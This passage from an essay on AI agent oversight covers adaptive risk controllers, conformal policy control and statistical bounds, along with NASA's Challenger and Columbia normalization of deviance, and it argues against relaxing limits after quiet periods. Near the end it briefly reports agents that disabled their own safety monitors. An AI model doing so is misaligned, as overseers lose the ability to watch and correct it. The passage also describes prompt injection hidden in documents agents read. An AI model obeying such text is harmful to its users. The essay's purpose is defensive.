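and the agent takes the action with the highest U(a) − λ · Δ(a), choosing the baseline if there is a tie. The penalty adapts attainable utility preservation, a method by Turner and colleagues that discourages actions that greatly change what an agent could achieve on a set of side goals. Since the formula ignores the direction of the difference, an action that overseers rate much better than the baseline receives the same penalty as one they rate much worse.

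Suppose an action scores 0.5 higher than the baseline on utility and has a penalty of 0.25. The baseline wins once λ reaches 0.5/0.25 = 2. The largest such ratio over all situations is the safe level, above which the agent always takes the baseline. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline never causes a loss, so the system is eventually safe with K = 1, and the average loss over n decisions is at most

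α + [(λ_safe − λ_start)/η + 1] / n.

This is useful only if the overseers notice at least some of the harm. If they score a harmful action almost the same as the baseline, so that its penalty is 0.01, the safe level for the same utility gap is 50. If the penalty is zero, no amount of caution stops the action, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Overman and Bayati also extend the theorem to imperfect feedback. Random errors in the reported losses that average out to zero add a term to the bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of decisions. For errors of typical size 0.2 over 300 decisions, the term is about 2.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. The effect of systematic errors, such as missed failures, doesn't shrink with more decisions. If reviewers notice one failure in ten, a controller with a 1% target holds the rate of noticed failures near 1%, while the true failure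 rate can be near 10%.

If news of a failure can arrive up to D decisions late, the bound allows D more failures. The Medicare breach took 54 days to come to OpenAI's attention. For an agent making 100 decisions a day, the same delay would allow up to 5,400 more failures.

### The coding test

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three candidate patches, each with a different amount of effort, and ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them. On about half of the issues, the most thorough patch contained a deliberate flaw. The patch with the least effort was the baseline and never contained a flaw of this kind.

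| Target | Flawed patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No limit | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The controller stayed close to each target up to 10% and somewhat below the 25% target. The solve rates are low partly because the agent had few steps. Overman and Bayati ran the agent once and replayed the controller's choices for each target, so every row uses the same patches.

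The solve rate is a better measure of what the overseers contribute than hitting the target, which the bookkeeping in step 1 nearly guarantees. An operator who ignored the overseers, took the most thorough patch on a random 9% of issues and used the baseline for the rest would also have accepted about 5% flawed patches. That operator would have solved about 13.5% of issues, compared with the controller's 14.3%. At the 10% target, the same calculation gives 15.0% for the operator and 15.3% for the controller, a difference of about one issue in 300. The controller's main advantage is that it found the right amount of caution without being given the rate at which the thorough patches were flawed.

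The controller also adjusted when the share of thorough patches with flaws changed. In a further test with a 5% target, that share jumped from 20% to 80% partway through and later fell back. While the share was high, the controller accepted 6.1% flawed patches, compared with 18.2% for a voting rule that refitted its threshold to the whole history. With GPT-5.4 as the agent and GPT-5.4-mini as the overseers, the rate at the 5% target was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten.

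### The text games

The second test used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of choose-your-own-adventure games with labels for unethical acts such as stealing and betrayal. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent played two of the games for 100 steps, ten times each. The baseline was the available action with the fewest violations, so the loss counted only violations that the agent could have avoided.

| Target | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
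|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The 15% target did not reduce reward in the first game, but it reduced reward by about a fifth in the second. The controller overshot the 5% target in both games, and Overman and Bayati think that 100 steps were too few for the extra term in the bound to become small.

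In the clearest comparison with a fixed limit, an agent in a small simulated world had to cross a grid without harming animals, whose numbers rose and fell with the seasons. The agent caused harm on about the same share of steps under the controller (22.9%) as under a fixed penalty (22.5%). It earned more reward under the controller, 70 against 62, because the controller relaxed the limit when animals were scarce and tightened it when they were common.

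### What the guarantee is worth

With α at 1%, a safe level of 3, a starting λ of 0 and η at 0.3, the bound on total failures over n decisions is 0.01n + 11. This allows an average failure rate of up to 12% over the first 100 decisions, and it takes about 1,100 decisions for the 0.01n term to reach 11.

Overman and Bayati give an example in which these early failures happen. An agent always faces the same two actions, a safe baseline and a harmful one that it prefers until λ reaches the safe level of 3. With the numbers above, the agent chooses the harmful action 11 times in a row while λ climbs from 0 to 3.267. It then chooses the baseline for 90 decisions as λ drifts back down. Once λ falls below 3, the agent chooses the harmful action again, and then on every hundredth decision indefinitely. The average failure rate approaches 1%, as the theorem guarantees. The controller never learns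 that the action is harmful, because λ depends only on how recent the failures were.

Starting with λ at 3.3 removes the 11 early failures, and the bound falls to 0.01n. The agent then makes 101 safe decisions before its first failure. An operator who doesn't know the safe level can start λ even higher, and the only drawback is that this takes more time. With an optimization budget, the operator would start with no selection and loosen the limit from there.

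Even a limit of 0 bits, which allows no selection, may not be safe enough for the theorem. The agent then imitates the company's engineers, who also destroy data occasionally. The eventually safe condition has to hold for every possible run, including one where bad luck causes several failures in a row. The strictest setting therefore has to be one that can't cause the harm, such as stopping and asking a person.

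The controller is unsuitable for permanent data loss. The server company tolerates 8 harms per million decisions. If α is set to that rate, each safe decision lowers λ by 2.4 millionths, so it takes about 125,000 safe decisions to undo the increase from one failure. Over the company's planned 1,250 decisions, λ would hardly move, and the bound would allow about 11 failures when the company can't accept even one. If the company instead set α at 1% to make the controller more responsive, 1,000 decisions without harm would lower λ from 3 to 0. Even if the true harm rate were one in a million, there would be a 99.9% chance of no harm in those 1,000 decisions, so the controller would remove all caution on almost no evidence.

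Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which operators also need to monitor individual actions. Having the controller count near misses instead helps only partly. If it counts each deletion of live data as a near miss, and the offline backup fails once in 1,000 restores, 11 early deletions carry a 1.1% chance of permanent loss, already above the company's 1% limit for the whole deployment.

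### Setting the cap from a safe policy's record

An operator can avoid learning from the agent's own failures by using records of a policy that he already trusts. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, do this with a cap on the density ratio, which makes theirs the closest published method to an optimization budget. It works as follows:

1. Record the safe policy's actions and whether each one broke a rule.
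2. Pick a candidate cap β. For every action, take the smaller of the optimized policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Weight each recorded outcome by how many times as likely its action is under the new policy. Add one imaginary record with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, to stand for the next action.
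4. Raise β from its lowest value and keep the last one before the weighted average loss exceeds the tolerated rate α.

Because of the rescaling, the final probability ratio can exceed β. Suppose the optimized policy picks almost entirely from the top eighth of actions, making each about 8 times as likely as under the safe policy. A β of 4 halves their probability, but rescaling roughly doubles it again, which brings the ratio back to about 8. An operator who measures optimization in bits should therefore use the ratio after rescaling.

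If n records contain no failures, their weights add up to about n, and the imaginary record passes the check only if its weight is at most about αn. At a tolerated rate α of 1%, 1,000 clean records allow a ratio of about 10, or 3.3 bits. The server company's tolerated rate is 8 in a million, so its log of 100,000 clean commands allows a ratio of 0.8. Because this is below 1, the log can't support even plain imitation, and a 3-bit limit would need about a million clean commands. *CORA* (2026), which blocks risky actions by phone agents, has the same floor, since its formula can't certify a harm rate below 1/(n + 1) from n clean trials.

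The rule of three would require three million clean commands for the same 3 bits because its guarantee is stronger. It gives a correct bound for 95% of the records the company might have collected, while the conformal bound holds on average over all of them, including unluckily clean ones. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends the stronger kind of bound when a single violation would be serious and enough data are available.

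Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most α plus a term that depends on how much β would change if one record were replaced. That term can be tolerable when α is 1% or 20%. When α is 8 in a million, the term exceeds α if replacing a record changes β by more than about one part in 100,000 on average. Keeping the change that small seems hard when one harmful record could change β a great deal. The theorem also assumes that the safe policy's own rate is below α and that the kind of work doesn't change.

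The experiments did not test rare harms. In one, the method held rule violations to 20% while a model chose its own training data. In another, a small language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of protein design. Without a limit, soon over 80% of its proposals were unusable. A limit that allowed somewhat more than 60% to be unusable gave slightly better results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

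Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object to relying on long-run averages. They describe a hospital whose contract allows errors in at most 5% of the answers its AI system releases. A cluster of early errors breaches the contract, and "averages cannot retire an incident that has already occurred". Their method runs a bet for each of 15 confidence thresholds, using the same kind of test, which stays valid however often the results are checked. The system releases answers only at thresholds whose bets have won enough, so it releases nothing at the start. An automatic checker marks the withheld answers too, so evidence still builds up. If the gap between the actual error rate and the allowed one is half as large, approving a threshold takes four times as long.

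Khosravi and Huo report that, of the ten methods they compared, only theirs kept both its guarantee and a flow of released answers in every test. The guarantee is loose at the start, because it lets the error rate exceed 5% by an amount proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers released. For 100 answers, that is ten percentage points before multiplying by any constants. The guarantee also covers only errors that the automatic checker can recognise.

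A system can also meet an overall target while its failures are concentrated in one type of input. For agents that call software tools, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this by giving each type of input, such as a password or a command, its own threshold and error allowance. If one call in 100 involves a password, an agent could mishandle every password and still meet a 1% target for all calls together.

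The server company can still use a controller for failures that are frequent, minor and quickly noticed, such as repairs that don't fix the fault. The per-decision account stays valid whatever rule picks the limits, so a controller can pick them. The company might let λ move the agent between 0 and 3 bits according to how its recent repairs turned out, and add each decision's risk of data loss at the current limit to the account. The controller's choices then affect how quickly the account reaches 1%, and the agent stops when it does, however well the repairs are going.

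## Why organizations relax limits after quiet periods

The controller's formula loosens the limit after a quiet stretch, and organizations often do the same without a formula. NASA is the best-documented case, because it lost two space shuttles after years of flying with faults that its own design rules didn't allow.

### Challenger's O-rings

Each shuttle launched with two solid-fuel rockets, or boosters, built from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, one as a backup, and a layer of putty was supposed to keep burning gas away from both. On 28 January 1986 a joint in Challenger's right booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart with seven people aboard.

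The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found warnings going back to 1977, when tests showed that a joint in the shuttle's boosters opened under pressure instead of closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol, which made the boosters, didn't expect significant problems, and NASA kept the design. The table shows what happened to the joint's O-rings in flight and why NASA flew again each time.

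| Flight | Damage | Reason for flying again |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas eroded a primary ring in each booster | Engineers calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time | Managers called the risk acceptable because exposure was short and there was a backup |
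| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup lost 0.032 | Engineers blamed a weak leak test and raised the test pressure |
| Six flights, July 1985 to January 1986 | Five had eroded rings or signs of heat | The booster project's manager waived a formal launch constraint each time |

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings. After 41-B, managers accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, about 5% less than the erosion on the ring that had still sealed in the test. A later model put the maximum at 0.070 inches. Engineers then found that a ring on 51-B had lost 0.171 inches. They explained the failure at NASA's top-level review before the next flight, but nobody mentioned that the damage was more than twice the prediction.

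The leak test probably made the damage more common. Before each launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings, and the air could blow holes in the putty that later let in jets of hot gas. When NASA raised the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds, it was 88%. Managers knew about the link but wanted the higher pressure because putty could hide a faulty ring at lower pressure.

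The records also contained a clear warning about cold weather, and Challenger's joints were at 31°F when it launched. The night before, managers had looked for a temperature pattern only among the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53 to 75°F, and saw none. According to the commission, 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage, as did all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was about one in 300.

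Much of this never reached the people who approved launches. After 51-C, the booster project's 18-page analysis named cold as a cause, but top management received a single page that did not mention it. The people who decided to launch Challenger did not know about the recent O-ring problems, or that Thiokol had initially advised in writing against launching below 53°F.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

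*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the commission's report, compares estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The shuttle's own record could not settle the disagreement. All 24 flights before Challenger's last had returned safely, which would happen 79% of the time at the engineers' estimated failure rate and almost always at the managers'. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would still have given the engineers' figure a 44% probability after those flights. Earlier solid-fuel rockets provided better evidence. Of their nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable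 for mature designs, and that extra care might bring the rate below 1 in 100.

By 2003, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1 in 56. If the managers' estimate of the failure rate had been right, the chance of losing two or more in that many flights would have been less than one in a million.

Feynman mainly criticized officials for treating earlier damage as evidence of safety. On one cold flight, gas had eroded a third of a ring's radius. A test ring had failed only when cut to its full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through a beam under its normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers never meant the beam to crack.

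He found a similar slide in the rules for the shuttle's main engines, which a different team looked after:

1. The original rule followed that of the US aviation regulator, the FAA. An engine could run for a given time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failing.
2. Because technicians often replaced major parts, NASA applied the rule to parts instead of whole engines.
3. Turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The FAA counts a crack as a failure, so the rule would have allowed about half that time. NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds.
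4. Defenders of the new limit pointed to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks. Two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.
5. Finally, NASA counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition, no engine had failed.

Feynman accepted that the last argument might be correct, because inspectors could replace cracked blades if the cracks grew slowly enough, but he doubted that anyone knew how fast they grew.

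### Drift within the rules

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and they come to see the departure as normal. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to keep to the schedule, but she concluded that they had largely followed the rules. At NASA, a waiver was a formal procedure that required documents and signatures, though to an outsider it looks like permission to break a rule.

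Much of the evidence about Challenger fits her account. NASA required backups for critical parts, and in 1982 it officially accepted that the second ring might not work as one. Managers then waived the requirement less than a week before the next flight. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, imposed the constraint on launches and then waived it for every flight. He told the commission that a constraint meant he had to present the latest data at each review and show that it was within past experience. But NASA didn't follow all of its own rules. Marshall was supposed to report launch constraints to higher management, which apparently never learned of this one.

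Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, call the same process fine-tuning. Engineers and managers with partly conflicting goals try to learn from experience, and repeated success makes them think future success is more likely. They adjust the system accordingly, which makes success less likely, and continue until something goes seriously wrong.

The server company could do this with its optimization budget. Suppose it starts with a limit of 3 bits and adds 1 bit after every 1,250 decisions without data loss, and the agent causes harm as often as the limit permits. The risk of data loss in each of the first five batches is then about 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, and the company has a 73% chance of getting through all five without any. It would then have its best record so far, 6,250 decisions without data loss, but the agent would be running at 8 bits, with a 27% chance of destroying data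 in the next batch.

### Columbia's foam

NASA changed its procedures after Challenger, but the pattern returned. Insulating foam covered the shuttle's large fuel tank, and the original design rules didn't allow debris to break off and endanger the shuttle. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged Columbia so badly on its first flight in 1981 that workers had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Every later flight also had debris damage, and managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

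Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a ramp near the front of the shuttle's external tank. In 1983 a 19-by-12-inch piece fell off, and NASA repaired the tiles and closed the case without fixing the foam. In 1992 a larger piece fell off on a flight that returned with the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history. One office called this an accepted risk, while another decided it wasn't a safety issue.

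In October 2002 a piece of foam from the ramp hit part of a booster. Managers rejected a recommendation to classify this as an anomaly, the label they had given every earlier ramp loss they knew of. The label would have required them to fix the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next flight. Instead they asked for a study by 5 December, though the next launch was due on 10 November, and then moved the deadline past the following flight as well. During the launch of that flight in January 2003, foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew.

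After the Challenger accident, NASA began calling a problem "in-family" if engineers had seen and analysed it before, to make sure that unfamiliar problems got more attention. As a result, a fault could get less attention because it kept happening. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compares the agency's engineering experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each larger deviation.

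The record of harmless foam losses was also very short. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA knew of four cases in which foam had come off this ramp. Investigators later found two more in old film. If each loss had the same independent chance of destroying a shuttle, four harmless losses would be consistent with a chance of up to 53% at 95% confidence, and six with a chance of up to 39%.

### Experiments with rare losses and lucky escapes

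Psychologists have found similar habits in people with no schedule to meet or career to protect. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible results and their probabilities. The other half saw two unmarked buttons. Each press showed one result drawn from that button's gamble, and the students could press as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

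In one choice, students could accept a certain loss of 3 or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had learned by pressing buttons. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of those who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with only 20% of those who had pressed buttons.

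Students typically pressed about 15 times in total. A student who presses the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples like these explain the results, without any error in how people weigh what they see. If that's right, an organization can reason correctly from its own experience and still take too much risk because it hasn't yet had a disaster.

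Near misses can make people more willing to take risks, even though they reveal a danger. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped a serious problem by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in every version. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much higher than after the failure. In another task, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through bad weather. Those told that the rover had come through similar weather unharmed were more willing to drive, even though everyone was given the same figure for the risk of damage.

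How a near miss is described also seems to affect how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin reported in 2012 that people took more risk after reading that a disaster hadn't happened, but became more careful after reading that it had almost happened. NASA could have described the failed O-ring on shuttle flight 51-B either way, because the backup ring had sealed but had also begun to erode.

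### AI agents and their overseers

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI, in an argument quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). He argues that companies let language models take actions with real consequences even though the models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker hides instructions in text they read. Since this usually goes well, people drop human oversight and "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison, a software developer, worries that nobody will care until an attack does real economic harm.

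A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety from attackers than from worn parts, because attackers can change their behaviour overnight. Suppose one in 100,000 of the documents an agent reads contains an attack, and half of the attacks succeed. The agent would have a 95% chance of reading 10,000 documents without harm. If attackers learned that the agent was worth attacking and put an attack in one document in 100, about 50 attacks would succeed in the next 10,000 documents.

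In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust that the agent has earned over time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were still watching and stepping in when they saw a reason.

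The figures may plausibly reflect growing trust, and a person who approves every step without looking adds little safety anyway. But the same figures would appear if users had become complacent about rare harms while still correcting ordinary mistakes. A user who has completed 750 sessions without losing any files has good evidence about errors that happen once in 100 sessions, but almost none about errors that happen once in 100,000. To tell trust from complacency, researchers would need to know whether experienced users catch dangerous actions as often as new users do.

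Developers face the same question when they decide whether to restore a paused system. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running internal model, it replayed a few known failures. That was limited evidence, but it was more than NASA had, because NASA kept flying without a fix for its joint.

A quiet period after such a restart is weaker evidence of safety if monitoring fails without anyone noticing. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes several cases in which agents started software with monitoring switched off.

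Organizations can also drop a limit without a quiet period. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The reason it gave was that it no longer wanted to stop alone while rivals continued, not that a clean record had made the pledge unnecessary. Better statistics would not prevent a change like this, because it wasn't based on an estimate of risk.

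The newsletter thezvi reprints an exchange from October 2026 about whether releasing systems in stages had encouraged carelessness. Miles Brundage wrote that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks developers should learn from use what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing systems with flaws that developers already know about, because this speeds up releases without teaching anyone anything. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that iterative deployment had been a great success. If further scaling turns out to be too dangerous, roon wrote, people will have learned this through it.

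Brundage's distinction applies well to NASA. Engineers learned from the second flight that gas could erode the rings. They learned little more about the cause from most of the later flights with erosion, because NASA was still flying with the same unsolved problem.

### How to tell learning from drift

Drift is easy to see after an accident. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Challenger commission's view that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that the accident was predictable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board is more cautious. It objects that Feynman's comparison of launching with eroded rings to Russian roulette is possible only in hindsight. Someone who plays Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's reviewers judged each flight separately and thought each one was safe.

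The objection is stronger for Columbia than for Challenger. In July 1985, six months before the Challenger accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo that people could die if a joint between segments failed as the nozzle joint on 51-B had. His colleague Bob Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. The danger was therefore visible before the accident, but these warnings didn't reach the people who could have stopped the launch. The Columbia board found no similar record of growing concern about foam, so a warning would have had to come from someone who questioned how much a few harmless strikes could prove.

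Accident investigators also study only organizations that had accidents. Many others may have relaxed a limit after a quiet period and been right to do so. A case chosen because it ended in a serious failure is therefore a poor test of Starbuck and Milliken's claim that fine-tuning continues until such a failure occurs.

The shuttle programme itself seems to have learned from failures in its main engines. The engines had 16 serious failures in about 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and 3 in the second. If the engines had not improved, the chance of 3 or fewer in the second half would have been about 1%. Engineers had also built special rigs to study the failures and changed the design. Feynman accepted that they had probably solved many of the problems, but he still put the chance that an unknown engine fault would end a mission at 1 in 500 or higher.

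Several signs can help an operator distinguish this kind of learning from drift:

1. Somebody changes a limit soon after the system exceeds it. NASA moved the blade limit to the point where cracks had appeared. If the server company raised its threshold from 8 deletions per million decisions to 12 just after recording ten, it would be doing the same.
2. People count near misses as successes. A deletion that the offline backup repairs shows that the backup works, but also that the agent deletes live data. The company's records should show both.
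3. The definition of failure becomes narrower while the system stays the same, as when a cracked blade no longer counted and only a broken one did.
4. Nobody knows the cause. The Columbia board writes that engineers knew what was happening to the rings and the foam but never why.
5. The record would probably have been clean even if the system were dangerous. The e^(−np) test checks this directly, and 24 safe shuttle flights fail it for a loss rate of 1 in 100.
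6. The deadline for a fix moves, but operation continues. After October 2002, NASA twice scheduled a flight before the answer about the foam was due.

None of these signs proves that a relaxation is wrong. The old threshold may have been badly chosen, for example. But the operator should write down the reason for the change and check whether it would have been just as convincing before the system crossed that threshold.

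### Safeguards against drift

Under the server company's written rule, a manager outside the team that runs the agent makes the decision. NASA's experience suggests that this isn't enough if the manager depends on the team for information. Senior reviewers at NASA got one page instead of 18, and Mulloy could both impose and waive the launch constraint. The person who approves a looser limit should therefore have access to the original logs, including decisions in which nothing went wrong, because NASA's managers missed the effect of cold by looking only at damaged flights. That person also needs the power to refuse, since the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's weakened safety staff could do little except confirm existing assessments.

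Outside approvers may also need experience from other industries. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on major launches before he resigned in October 2026. According to thezvi, he said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had worked on keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called Robinson's central criticism substantial and correct.

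An expiry date puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a limit loose, because the limit otherwise tightens again. But NASA's waivers covered one flight at a time, and Mulloy kept renewing the O-ring waiver while the cause remained unsolved. An expiry date works only if renewal requires new evidence. The company could let its 4-bit limit expire after about 470,000 checked decisions at 4 bits, most of them rehearsals on a copy of the servers. If reviewers notice 80% of deletions and find none in that many decisions, that is just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the deletion rate is below 8 in a million. The limit should then return to 3 bits automatically, because a busy manager who had to restore it could leave the loose limit in place indefinitely.

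Near-miss reports supply evidence for both of these safeguards if they reach people outside the team. Nobody entered the first O-ring erosion, in 1981, in Marshall's problem-tracking system, and two of the foam losses went unnoticed for years because nobody had reviewed the film carefully enough. The company should automatically log every deletion that a backup repairs and every action that a scanner blocks, so that the count doesn't depend on someone judging an event serious. For events that only people can spot, staff need to be able to report without fear of punishment. NASA has collected confidential reports of errors and close calls in American aviation since 1976, and the FAA generally doesn't fine pilots for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

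Each report should also name the safeguard that prevented the harm and estimate how often that safeguard fails. For example, an engineer would write "the agent deleted a live database, and only the offline backup, which fails once in 1,000 restores, saved it" rather than "no data lost". "No data lost" sounds like a success, so it is easy to treat as a reason to loosen the limit.
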